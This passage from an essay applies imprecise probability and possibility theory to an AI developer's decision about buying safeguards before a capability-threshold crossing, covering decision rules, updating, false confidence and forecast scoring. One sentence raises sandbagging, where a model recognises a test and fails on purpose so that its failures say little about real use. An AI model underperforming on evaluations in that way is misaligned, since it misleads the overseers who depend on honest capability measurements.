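The last column shows how much the developer's choice depends on the safeguards costing 8. If they cost 30, for example, a cautious developer would still buy them, but one who minimises regret would wait under either forecast.

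A cautious developer makes the same choice under both forecasts, whatever the safeguards cost, because the rule uses only the upper probability of a crossing, which is 40% in both. A possibility measure cannot give informative lower and upper bounds on the same event, but that does not affect the cautious developer's choice here. It would if the possibility forecaster had kept the lower bound instead and given [0.1, 1], because the developer would then pay anything up to 100 for safeguards.

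The screening rules can disagree when there is a third option. Suppose the developer can also take a half-measure that costs 5 now and reduces the loss from a crossing to 50. Its expected loss is 5 + 50p, which is better than acting if p is below 6% and better than waiting if p is above 10%. Neither acting nor waiting beats it at every probability the possibility measure allows, so maximality permits it. But waiting is better than the half-measure when p is 8% or less, and acting is better when p is 8% or more. The half-measure is therefore never the best of the three, and E-admissibility excludes it.

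Interval dominance is even more permissive. Under the possibility measure, waiting and also throwing away 1 has an expected loss between 1 and 41. This range overlaps with that of every other option, so interval dominance permits it. Chandler proves that maximality, E-admissibility and the cautious and optimistic rules never permit an option that is worse than another in every state, whereas interval dominance can.

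### The Choquet integral

The highest and lowest expected losses were easy to find because waiting can end in only two ways. When the loss can take more than two levels, numerical possibility theory uses the Choquet integral. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012) write this integral as a sum of layers in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*. Each layer is the increase from one loss level to the next, weighted by the possibility that the loss reaches the higher level.

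Suppose waiting leads to a loss of 100 if the first crossing comes in 2027, 50 if it comes in 2028, and 0 if it comes later. The loss is at least 50 if the crossing comes by the end of 2028, which has possibility 1. It is 100 only if the crossing comes in 2027, which has possibility 0.4. The upper expected loss is therefore 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.4 = 70. The lower expected loss replaces these possibilities with the corresponding necessities, 0.3 and 0, which gives 50 × 0.3 + 50 × 0 = 15.

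Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, give the same quantity as an integral:

upper expected loss = ∫₀¹ (largest loss among outcomes with π above s) ds.

For s below 0.4, the largest loss is 100, and for s between 0.4 and 1 it is 50, which again gives 70. This is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the possibility measure's set, found without searching the set. One distribution that reaches it gives 40% to 2027 and 60% to 2028. All the decision rules for sets of probabilities can therefore be used with numerical possibility theory, and the disputes about those rules apply there too.

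### How much caution

Martin and colleagues defend the cautious rule. They argue that because the set doesn't indicate which distributions are more likely, the only way to be sure the expected loss is small is to make its upper limit small. They show that in their setting the optimistic rule amounts to treating the most possible state as certain, which they call naive. In the safeguards example, this means acting as if the crossing will come in 2028. They reject Hurwicz's compromise because putting weight on the best case either changes nothing or moves the choice toward the naive one.

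This defence rests partly on Martin and colleagues' view that data can refute a hypothesis but never confirm it, which leads them to give lower probabilities no weight. A developer who thinks "at least 10%" is the important part of a forecast has no reason to accept that view.

They also show that expected losses from a single distribution can be too low. They simulated 5,000 data sets of 15 trials each and imagined statisticians who take on a loss in return for a payment equal to their own estimate of it. A Bayesian who started from a uniform distribution lost 0.0025 on average, while someone who charged the possibilistic upper expected loss gained 0.0069. The gap is partly automatic, since the upper expected loss is the higher price. The Bayesian's average loss is more informative, though it concerns repeated use of data and not a one-off judgement by an expert.

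*Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (Strat, 2013) uses a carnival wheel to explain what a weight like Hurwicz's could mean. The wheel has ten equal sectors. Four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10, one pays $20, and a cover hides the last. If the cover hides $1, a spin is worth $5.50 on average, and if it hides $20, a spin is worth $7.40. To decide whether to pay $6 for a spin, the player needs a probability ρ that the hidden amount is the one the player would have chosen. The spin is worth $5.50 + $1.90ρ. If the carnival hawker chose the amount, ρ should be 0, so the player should refuse.

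In the safeguards decision, w is the probability that whatever the forecaster does not know turns out badly, and the developer should act if w is above 20%. Nobody picks the date of a crossing to hurt the developer, so there is less reason for complete pessimism than at the carnival. But a developer who can name w has in effect assigned a crossing a single probability of 0.4w, and could have started from that number.

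### Deciding from an ordering alone

Expected losses need degrees of possibility that work as bounds on probability. If 0.4 means only "less possible than 0.5", there is nothing to multiply the loss by. Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a rule for this case that uses only maximums, minimums and reversal of the scale. Each outcome has a utility u from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The cautious version and its optimistic counterpart are:

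- Pessimistic utility: the minimum, over all states, of max(1 − π, u).
- Optimistic utility: the maximum, over all states, of min(π, u).

An option has a high pessimistic utility if its outcome is good in every state that isn't hardly possible. It has a high optimistic utility if its outcome is good in at least one state that is quite possible. When every state is fully possible, the pessimistic utility is the utility of the option's worst outcome, and ranking options this way is a criterion proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald.

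In the safeguards decision, suppose acting has utility 0.8 whether or not the threshold is crossed in 2027, while waiting has utility 0 if it is crossed and 1 if it is not. A crossing has possibility 0.4, and no crossing has possibility 1.

| Option | Pessimistic utility | Optimistic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act | min(max(0.6, 0.8), max(0, 0.8)) = 0.8 | max(min(0.4, 0.8), min(1, 0.8)) = 0.8 |
| Wait | min(max(0.6, 0), max(0, 1)) = 0.6 | max(min(0.4, 0), min(1, 1)) = 1 |

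A pessimist acts and an optimist waits, as with the numerical rules.

*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2001) derives both utilities from conditions on preferences, as Leonard Savage had done for expected utility. If a person's complete ranking of the available acts meets certain conditions, the person must be choosing as if by a possibility distribution and one of these utilities. This partly answers Walley's complaint that nobody had said what the degrees mean, since an observer could in principle test the conditions against people's choices. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013) describe the framework as made for one-shot decisions. That suits a first crossing, where a developer cannot count on gains and losses averaging out over many repetitions.

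#### A common scale

The pessimistic utility of waiting, 0.6, is the necessity of no crossing. Comparing it with the 0.8 for acting means comparing a degree of certainty with a degree of utility, which makes sense only if the two share a scale. If the utilities only ranked the outcomes, the developer could relabel 0.8 as 0.5, which still lies between the worst outcome and the best. Acting would then have a pessimistic utility of 0.5, below the 0.6 for waiting, and the choice would reverse even though the developer's preferences had not.

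Fargier and Perny (2013) point out that the ordinal rules share this assumption with expected utility, and they describe two methods that avoid it. One compares the options only in the most plausible states. The other compares the plausibility of the states in which each option does better. In the example, the most plausible state is a crossing in 2028, where waiting is better. Waiting also does better in every state except a crossing in 2027, and those states have possibility 1, against 0.4 for a crossing in 2027. Both methods therefore lead to waiting, and would even if the harm from a crossing in 2027 were a million instead of 100. Because the size of the harm makes no difference to either method, both are a poor basis for a decision about safeguards.

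#### The decisive state

The result of an ordinal rule also depends only on the state that sets the minimum or maximum. A worse way of waiting might have utility 0 after a crossing, like ordinary waiting, but only 0.7 otherwise. Its pessimistic utility is min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6, the same as for ordinary waiting, although it is worse in the states that are fully possible. The lower expected utility from the Choquet integral is 0.42 for the worse option and 0.6 for ordinary waiting.

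In *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, Giang and Shenoy (2013) prove that if the worse of two prizes in a gamble is fully possible, a pessimist values the gamble as if that prize were certain. The pessimist therefore gives a certain disaster the same value as a gamble in which disaster and complete success are both fully possible, which Giang and Shenoy find unreasonable. An optimist makes the opposite mistake and treats the same gamble as a certain success.

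Their alternative describes each outcome by a pair ⟨λ, μ⟩, where λ is the possibility of the best prize and μ the possibility of the worst, and at least one of them is 1. They assume four things:

- The person can rank all options consistently.
- Among gambles between the best and worst prizes, the person prefers a higher λ and a lower μ.
- Swapping part of a gamble for something equally good leaves its value unchanged.
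- Every outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and worst prizes.

From these they derive a single rule that includes the pessimistic and optimistic utilities as special cases. In the safeguards example, waiting is the pair ⟨1, 0.4⟩. To place acting on the same scale, the developer must name the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that is as good as paying for safeguards. A pessimist's 0.8 corresponds to ⟨1, 0.2⟩, which is better than waiting, while an optimist's 0.8 corresponds to ⟨0.8, 1⟩, which is worse. Pessimism is then part of how a person values safeguards and doesn't require a separate theory.

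This makes the common scale easier to understand, because people express utilities in degrees of possibility from the start. It also separates the certain disaster, ⟨0, 1⟩, from the open gamble, ⟨1, 1⟩. But it still neglects other states. With 0.7 written as ⟨1, 0.3⟩, the worse way of waiting gets ⟨1, 0.4⟩, the same value as ordinary waiting. Any rule built only from maximums and minimums has trouble with such cases, so a developer who can defend numerical degrees of possibility has good reason to use the Choquet integral.

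### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no decision rule can rescue ranges and sets of probabilities, which he calls "unsharp". He imagines a person who will receive two offers, one straight after the other, about some claim H, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

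Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true, so refusing both is always worse than taking both, and the person knows in advance that both will be offered. A rational person may still take only one, since someone nearly sure of H expects to do better with Bet B alone. Someone who assigns H a single probability never refuses both, because Bet A is worth taking when that probability is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking when it is above 40%.

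Now suppose the person's range for H is 10% to 80%. The expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for Bet A, and from −$7.50 to $10 for Bet B. Permissive rules such as E-admissibility make each bet optional, so it seems the person may refuse both.

Elga considers several repairs. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but the evidence was supposed not to support such a precise number. The range could narrow after each choice to fit it, but then putting on a rain poncho would make someone more confident of rain. The person could plan to keep later choices consistent with earlier ones. Elga objects that whether to take Bet B would then depend on whether Bet A had come first, although the money at stake in Bet B is the same either way. He concludes that perfectly rational people have single probabilities.

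Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the cautious rule escapes his argument, after Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. Suppose someone who knows nothing about H looks ahead to both bets. If they take Bet A, they will also take Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5 while Bet A alone could lose $10. If they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing. The cautious choice is therefore to take Bet A and then Bet B.

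With other ranges, the cautious rule may favour only one bet. At 90% to 95%, for example, the person refuses Bet A and takes Bet B. But Chandler proves that the rule never permits refusing both, whatever the range, provided that the person foresees their later choices and expects not to change their opinion about H. He shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance do permit refusing both under the same conditions. Chandler also questions whether refusing both is irrational. The person chooses about one bet at a time, never between "both" and "neither", so the usual rule against choosing an option that is worse in every state does not apply.

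Other replies go further. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, because no one has to use the same distribution for two separate choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, hold that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem goes away if an imprecise degree of belief is a case of vagueness.

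The argument also applies to numerical possibility measures, since each of them describes a set of probabilities. Suppose a developer relies on the possibility forecaster's range of [0, 0.4] for the probability of a crossing by the end of 2027. One bet loses 70 if there is a crossing and wins 30 otherwise, so it is worth taking if the probability of a crossing is below 0.3. Another wins 80 if there is a crossing and loses 20 otherwise, so it is worth taking if that probability is above 0.2. Because both thresholds lie inside the range, maximality permits the developer to refuse both bets, even though together they guarantee a gain of 10.

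A cautious developer who looks ahead takes both bets, as in Elga's example. A developer using the pessimistic ordinal rule also avoids refusing both, as long as the rule's scale ranks a gain of 10 above no gain. Taking the bet against a crossing keeps the sure gain available. Under this rule, a developer who refuses that bet will refuse the other one too, because it loses 20 if there is no crossing, which is fully possible. So Elga's argument is a reason to avoid permissive rules, but it does not favour either probability ranges or possibility measures.

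Fargier and colleagues show that the ordinal utilities let a planner work backwards from the final decisions, which a computer can do quickly even for large decision trees. The Choquet integral does not allow this, because a part of a plan that looks best on its own may not belong to the best plan overall. Finding the best plan is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### What more information is worth

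Elga notes in his errata that the cautious rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Iskandar's 2026 paper partly explains when this happens, which matters to a developer deciding how much to spend on tests and research.

Suppose research could reveal, before the decision, whether a crossing will come by the end of 2027. The developer would then buy safeguards only if they were needed, and its expected loss would be 8p. If p is a single number, the research is worth the reduction in expected loss, which is 92p when p is below 8% and 8(1 − p) when p is above it.

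Iskandar distinguishes two ways of extending the value of information to a set of distributions. One is to calculate the ordinary value for every distribution and report the lowest and highest. By this method, the research is worth between 0 and 7.36 under the possibility measure, and between 4.80 and 7.20 under the ranges. The other is to fix a decision rule and ask how much the information improves the result, as judged by that rule. Without the research, a cautious developer acts and loses 8. With it, the expected loss is at most 8 × 0.4 = 3.20, so the research is worth 4.80 under either forecast.

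If the research costs 4, buying it is the better choice under every distribution in the range forecaster's set. It is the better choice under only some of the distributions the possibility measure allows, but the cautious rule still favours it.

The cautious value of information can lie outside the range of ordinary values. In one of Iskandar's examples, one action gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, another does the reverse, and nothing is known about which state holds. The ordinary value of perfect information is between 0 and 1, depending on the distribution. A cautious person can guarantee only −1 without the information and 1 with it, so it is worth 2 to them. If they may toss a coin between the actions, they can guarantee an expected gain of 0 without the information, which reduces its value to 1, the top of the ordinary range.

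Iskandar also applies the method to a medical decision about the side effects of chemotherapy. Under a single reference distribution, perfect information was worth about £329 per patient. Across a set of distributions built from twelve combinations of evidence, it was worth from £84 to £514, and the cautious value was about £189. Which treatment was better also depended on the evidence. If information had to be worth £250 to justify its cost, someone using only the reference distribution would have concluded that it was clearly worth buying, which the evidence as a whole did not support.

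Iskandar proves that under the cautious rule, information never has negative value if the person can commit beforehand to any policy, including one that ignores the result. Its value can be negative if the person has to respond to the result. The problem Elga mentions arises when people apply the cautious rule afresh after each piece of news. A developer can avoid it by writing down before a test what it will do after each result, and keeping to that plan. Elga doubts that a person who cares only about money has any reason to keep to a plan, but a developer that has published its policy usually has other reasons to do so.

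### Ignorance and bad tails

A developer may be cautious because it doesn't know the probability of a threshold crossing, or because it especially dislikes very bad outcomes. These reasons are largely unrelated, and the second can matter even if the developer knows the probability exactly.

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of a crossing is 5%. The expected loss is then 5 for waiting and 8 for safeguards, and the cautious rule has no effect because there is only one distribution. But a developer may care most about the worst tenth of cases. A crossing accounts for half of those, so their average loss from waiting is 50, and by that standard safeguards are better. This average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level τ = 0.1.

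People can easily confuse the two kinds of caution, because CVaR is also a highest expected loss over a set of distributions. That set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/τ times as probable as the original one does. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with different settings. The level τ controls aversion to bad tails, and α controls how well a distribution must explain the data, relative to the best one, to stay in the set of candidate distributions. With α at 1, only the best estimate remains, and with τ at 1, the method reduces to the cautious rule for expected losses.

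One test of the combination used a simulated driving task. A short route through three hazardous squares is better on average than a long detour, but about 27% of drives on the short route end in a crash. The agents learn from a fixed set of records, in which the hazardous squares may appear only a few times.

An agent that used the best estimate and average reward always took the short route. An agent that used the best estimate and CVaR avoided it once the records contained enough crashes. When no crashes had been recorded, it estimated the probability of a crash at zero and drove into the hazard. The agent that combined CVaR with a set of distributions never crashed, however few observations it had. A developer that estimated the chance of a first crossing from the number of past crossings would also get zero, and no degree of risk aversion would correct that estimate.

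## Learning from evidence and scoring forecasts

If 2027 ends without a crossing, both forecasters in the running example have to revise their views on a crossing by the end of 2028. One had given it [N, Π] = [0.3, 1], and the other a probability range of 30% to 70%.

The possibility forecaster deletes 2027 from the list. The remaining degrees are 1 for 2028, 0.7 for 2029, 0.5 for 2030 and 0.3 for later or never. One of them is still 1, so they need no adjustment. After a year of evidence, a crossing by the end of 2028 still has Π = 1 and N = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

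The range forecaster has more to do. The usual method is the generalized Bayes rule, which Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, take from Walley: condition each distribution in the set separately, and keep all the results. Let F27 and F28 be the probabilities that a distribution gave to a crossing by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2028. Once 2027 has passed without a crossing, that distribution gives a crossing by the end of 2028 the probability

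(F28 − F27)/(1 − F27).

- The lowest value is 0. It comes from distributions in which F27 and F28 are equal, for example both 0.3, because these gave a crossing *during* 2028 no chance.
- The highest value comes from F28 = 0.7 and F27 = 0.1, and is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

Learning this evidence therefore widens the forecaster's range from 30%–70% to 0%–67%. The upper end hardly moves, but the lower end falls to zero because some distributions had put the whole 30% in 2027.

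### When the favoured year passes too

Conditioning is harder when it removes the most possible outcome. If 2028 also passes without a crossing, the possibility forecaster's remaining degrees are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but one outcome must have degree 1. A forecaster who treats the degrees as numbers divides them all by 0.7, which gives 1, 0.71 and 0.43. A forecaster who uses only their order raises 2029 to 1 and keeps the other two at 0.5 and 0.3. The two rules agreed after 2027 because 2028 still had degree 1.

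| Method | Crossing by the end of 2029, given none by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Possibility, dividing by the highest degree | [0.29, 1] |
| Possibility, using only the order | [0.5, 1] |
| The possibility measure's set of probabilities, under the generalized Bayes rule | [0, 1] |
| The range forecaster's set, under the same rule | [0, 0.79] |

The third row starts from the same information as the first, yet it is vacuous. One distribution in the possibility measure's set gave 30% to 2028 and 70% to 2029, so if there is no crossing by the end of 2028, a crossing in 2029 becomes certain. Another gave 70% to 2028 and 30% to after 2029 or never, so the same observation makes a crossing in 2029 impossible. Dividing by 0.7 in effect keeps only the distributions that gave this observation a probability of 70%, the highest the set allowed. That excludes the second distribution, which gave the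 observation 30%.

Possibilistic conditioning therefore favours distributions that predicted well, while the generalized Bayes rule doesn't compare how well they predicted. Favouring them lets the possibility forecaster keep some information, but it also means that the 0.29 is no longer a safe lower bound on the probability. A forecaster whose favourite year has just been ruled out may not want a rule that makes the next year fully possible and gives it some certainty.

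### Dilation

A range can also widen whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. In Walley's example, two fair coins have an unknown connection. Before either toss, the probability of heads on the second coin is exactly 1/2. If the first coin lands heads, the probability of heads on the second ranges from 0 to 1, because the second may copy the first or reverse it. The range is the same if the first lands tails, so the observer knows in advance that looking at the first coin will make a precise probability for the second imprecise.

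Two capability thresholds would behave the same way if each had a 50% chance of being crossed and nobody knew how they were related. Learning whether the cyber threshold had been crossed would, whatever the answer, widen the forecast for the biological one from 50% to the full range of 0% to 100%. This is one way a cautious person can end up paying to avoid information.

The passing of 2027 was not dilation, because if a model had crossed the threshold that year, the probability range for a crossing by the end of 2028 would have narrowed to the single value 1.

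Possibilistic conditioning cannot dilate. At least one of an event and its opposite is always fully possible. If the fully possible one happens, the forecaster deletes the outcomes it rules out and keeps the other degrees unchanged. Deleting outcomes cannot raise the possibility of any other event or its opposite, so the gap between that event's necessity and possibility cannot widen in that case. This is a limited advantage for forecasters who dislike dilation. A possibility measure could not have represented the fair coins, and a forecaster who wants the degrees to remain valid bounds on probability has to use the generalized Bayes rule, which can dilate.

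### Twenty failures, starting from ignorance

Suppose a forecaster initially knows nothing about a model's success rate θ on a dangerous task, then sees the model fail in all 20 trials. Assume that the trials are independent and that θ is the same in each.

Someone who starts with a fully vacuous set of probabilities learns nothing useful from these twenty failures. The set contains a distribution that puts all its probability on θ = 0.99. Twenty failures are extremely improbable under that distribution, but conditioning on them cannot change it, because it gives no probability to any other value. The same is true of a distribution that puts all its probability on 0.999, and so on. The probability of success on the next trial therefore still ranges from 0 to 1, as it would after 20,000 failures. Martin concludes more generally that nobody who starts from complete ignorance can learn by the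 generalized Bayes rule. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Aron Vallinder argued in 2018 that it affects many more cases than people had noticed, and that it is hard to avoid without giving up the idea that the set should contain every distribution the evidence allows.

Walley's remedy is to start from *near*-ignorance. His model includes only priors equivalent to a fixed number s of imaginary earlier trials, divided between successes and failures in any proportion. Before any real trials, the probability of a success ranges from 0 to 1. After k successes in n trials, it ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With 0 successes in 20 trials and s = 2, the lower probability is 0 and the upper is 2/22, or about 0.09. The upper probability falls to 1% only after 198 failures in a row.

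The possibility forecaster starts with π = 1 for every success rate θ and multiplies it by the relative likelihood of θ. This is the probability of the data under θ divided by their probability under the best-fitting θ. Martin and colleagues note that statisticians have studied this use of likelihood extensively. Here the best fit is θ = 0, which makes the 20 failures certain. A success rate of 10% therefore gets possibility 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and a rate of 50% gets about 0.000001.

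The 0.09 and the 0.12 are different quantities. The first is an upper probability that the *next trial* succeeds, and the second is the possibility of a *long-run rate* of 10%. But both models can answer both questions:

| Starting point | Upper probability that the next trial succeeds | Upper probability (or possibility) that the rate is at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous set, generalized Bayes rule | 1 | 1 |
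| Walley's model, s = 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Walley's model, s = 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Possibility from relative likelihood | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The last two rows are exactly equal because, when there have been no successes, the most pessimistic prior with s = 1 gives a probability of (1 − θ)²⁰ that the rate is at least θ, which is also the relative likelihood. So the gap between 0.09 and 0.12 is no evidence that one theory is more cautious than the other. On either question alone, Walley's model is the more cautious of the two with s = 2, and they agree with s = 1.

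A forecaster who uses a possibility measure learns from an equally vacuous start because the update compares values of θ by how well they predicted the data. Forecasters who use sets of distributions can do something similar. For example, Löhr and colleagues drop distributions that explain the data much worse than the best one.

Both methods also assume that the trials resemble real use. If the model recognised the test and failed on purpose, the forecaster would learn little from 20 failures about θ in real use, whichever update rule they used.

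### False confidence

Probability distributions that start from a default prior avoid belief inertia, but they have a different problem, called false confidence. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) identified it in work on preventing satellite collisions.

Suppose two satellites will pass close to each other. They collide if the distance between their centers falls below R, their combined radius. Tracking data give an estimate of their relative position, with an error of standard deviation S in each of two directions. Analysts turn this estimate into a probability distribution for the true relative position. The collision probability is the share of that distribution within a circle of radius R.

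If the best estimate is a direct hit, the collision probability is 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), the highest it can be for a given quality of data.

| Tracking error S, as a multiple of R | Highest collision probability the analyst can compute | Lowest confidence in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 99.88% |

When the tracking error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the analyst is always at least 99.5% confident that they are safe, even if they are about to collide. Errors this large are normal, because satellites measure metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres. Worse tracking spreads the distribution over a larger area and leaves less of it inside the collision circle. A large random push from a faulty thruster really would make a hit less likely, but poor tracking does not, because it has no effect on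 where the satellites are.

Operators can respond by taking even small collision probabilities seriously. A NASA group treats anything above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would catch a head-on collision. It would catch 91.2% of them when the position error is ten times the objects' combined radius, and 64.8% when it is twenty times. Above about 34 times, it would catch none, because no possible data could raise the computed probability above the threshold. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, a warning is therefore possible only when the error is below about 170 metres.

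The satellite case illustrates the theorem that Martin uses against single probabilities. If a method produces continuous distributions with a bounded density, then however high we set the probability that counts as confidence, there is some false hypothesis to which the method will almost always assign at least that probability. The proof takes an interval around the true value so small that the distribution will almost always give it very little probability. The hypothesis that the value lies outside the interval is false, but it gets all the remaining probability.

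Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that the fault lies in how analysts reach the distribution. Analysts start with a flat prior over positions and use it to derive a distribution for the distance. The alternative is to work out how the *measured* distance would vary for each true distance, and build the distribution from that. In their example R is 2 and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites just collide. The error is 2.5 and the measured distance is 5. The Bayesian 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes the true distance and gives a collision a probability below 5%. The other method gives an interval from 0 to 8.63 and a confidence of 22% in a collision. In simulations at many noise levels, it wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in safety only about 5% of the time.

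Cunen and colleagues' method still produces a single distribution, so the satellite case alone does not prove that analysts need possibility measures or probability ranges. The two groups disagree partly because Cunen and colleagues defend statements about intervals, while the theorem also covers hypotheses such as "anywhere except this tiny interval".

Capability thresholds are mostly a safer case, because a model crosses one by scoring anywhere above a line, whereas a satellite collides only inside a small bounded region. Suppose a model has a measured score of 45 and the line is at 50. With a flat prior, the probability that its true score is above the line is 16% if the standard error is 5 and 46% if it is 50. Noisier testing makes this model look more dangerous, although it would make a model with a measured score of 55 look less dangerous.

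There is more reason to worry about false confidence when estimating novices' uplift from a model, because uplift is a ratio. Martin reports a conjecture that false confidence tends to arise for ratios and other non-linear functions of the quantities in a statistical model. His demonstration estimated where a fitted line crosses zero, which depends on the ratio of its intercept to its slope. Over 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 points each, a standard Bayesian analysis often gave high probability to a false answer. A developer that reports "95% probability that uplift is below the threshold" should therefore check by simulation how often its method would report that for a model whose uplift is above the threshold.

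### Calibrated possibility

Balch and colleagues propose a standard that rules out such failures. A method is valid if, for any false hypothesis and any α between 0 and 1, it gives that hypothesis a degree of belief of at least 1 − α in no more than a proportion α of data sets. No continuous probability distribution can meet this standard for every hypothesis, but ordinary confidence regions can, because they assign belief only to sets that contain the whole region. If satellite operators manoeuvred whenever two objects' four-standard-deviation confidence regions overlapped, they would cap the chance of a collision at 0.227% per encounter, however poor the tracking.

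Martin's inferential models extend this from one confidence region to a whole possibility distribution. The relative likelihood ranks the possible values of θ by how well they fit the data, but the degrees it gives have no guaranteed error rate. He therefore replaces each degree with a probability:

π(θ) = the probability, if θ were the true value, of data that fit θ no better than the actual data do.

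If the true success rate were 10%, all 20 attempts would fail in 12.2% of experiments. Six or more successes, which would fit that rate even worse, would have a probability of 1.1%. Adding the two gives the 10% rate a calibrated possibility of about 0.13, a little above its relative likelihood of 0.12. The correction is larger for a 1% rate, which has a relative likelihood of 0.82 but a calibrated possibility of 1, because no outcome would fit that rate better than the 20 failures observed.

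This gives the degrees a meaning that anyone can check. The true rate gets a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of experiments, so the rates with a higher possibility, here from 0 to about 14%, form a 95% confidence interval. A false hypothesis gets a necessity above 0.95 in at most 5% of experiments. Martin acknowledges that a vacuous answer would also pass these tests, so he adds a result showing that, with enough data and under the usual conditions, the possibility distribution becomes as narrow as the best standard methods allow. For capability tests, this interpretation is the best answer yet to Walley's complaint that nobody had explained what a degree of possibility means.

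The formula does not help with the date of a first crossing, because it needs a probability for each set of data under each value of θ, and there is no such model for the year of a first crossing. Martin has a version for predicting the next case from earlier ones, which needs only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In this version, the possibility of a candidate value is the share of all cases, including the candidate, that look at least as unusual as the candidate. With n earlier cases, that share is at least 1/(n + 1), so four comparable crossings would let a forecaster lower a possibility to 0.2. With no earlier crossings, every possibility is 1, so the calibrated forecast of a first crossing is vacuous. The 0.4 and 0.7 in the running example are judgements, and no theorem about error rates supports them.

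### Does scoring force people to use probability?

A judgement about a future event can be scored once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

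The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in *Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability* (1982) that if forecasts are scored, probability is the only sensible way to express uncertainty. Suppose people give each event a number, each number receives a penalty, and the penalties are added. It would be foolish to state numbers if others were certain to receive a lower total penalty. The possibility forecaster gave a crossing by the end of 2027 a possibility of 0.4 and its opposite a possibility of 1. Under the Brier score, the total penalty is 0.6² + 1² = 1.36 if there is a crossing and 0.4² + 0² = 0.16 if there is not. The probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 would receive lower penalties in both cases, 1.28 and 0.08. Lindley proved that under any reasonable penalty, numbers avoid being beaten in every case only if a fixed transformation turns them into probabilities.

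I. R. Goodman, Hung Nguyen and Gerald Rogers replied in 1991 that this does not exclude non-additive measures, since the stated numbers need not add up as probabilities do. For instance, suppose the penalty for stating x is (1 − √x)² if the event happens and x if it does not. A forecaster then minimizes the expected penalty by stating the square of their probability. Someone who thinks a crossing has a 50% chance states 0.25 for a crossing and 0.25 for no crossing. These numbers sum to 0.5 and form a belief function, and no other pair is certain to get a lower total penalty.

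The reply is correct, but it does little to support possibility theory. The squared numbers can be converted back into a single probability, but no fixed rule converts degrees of possibility this way. Someone who is completely ignorant gives possibility 1 to both a crossing and no crossing, so by symmetry a possibility of 1 would have to convert to a probability of 1/2. But a certain event also has possibility 1, which would have to convert to a probability of 1.

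A better objection is that Lindley allows only one number per event, while a probability range and a pair [N, Π] each use two. His theorem shows that a degree of possibility alone cannot replace a probability. Dubois and Prade would accept this, since they always pair it with a degree of necessity. The theorem doesn't settle whether such pairs can be scored well.

### Why a vacuous forecast cannot be wrong

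Suppose again that 2027 ends without a crossing, and that the forecast was "10% to 40%". The Brier score needs one number, not a range. One option is to pick a single number from the range and score that. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), about a medical expert system, did this with imprecise assessments. If the chosen number is the midpoint, "10% to 40%" and "24% to 26%" always get the same score, so the score does not reflect the ranges' different widths.

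Another option is to score the range by its best or its worst member:

| Forecast of a crossing by the end of 2027 | Best member: no crossing / crossing | Worst member: no crossing / crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.06 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.56 |
| 10% to 40% | 0.01 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.81 |
| 0% to 40% | 0 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 1 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If a probability range is scored by its best member, the vacuous forecast gets a perfect score whatever happens, because it excludes nothing. A forecast that assigns possibility 1 to every year can't be wrong either, since no year would have surprised the forecaster. Scoring the range by its worst member instead gives the vacuous forecast the worst possible score, so an honest person with no information does better by saying 50%.

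The obvious repair, scoring a range by its most accurate probability and adding a penalty for vagueness, fails because no size of penalty gives both informed and ignorant forecasters a reason to report honestly. Let c be the penalty for "0% to 100%". A report of 50% receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If c is below 0.25, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% does better by pretending to know nothing. If c is above 0.25, a forecaster who knows nothing does better by reporting 50%. At c = 0.25, the two reports score the same. If the penalty for vagueness is also proportional to the width of the range, "25% to 75%" then receives 0.0625 + 0.125, or about 0.19, whatever happens, which beats both honest reports.

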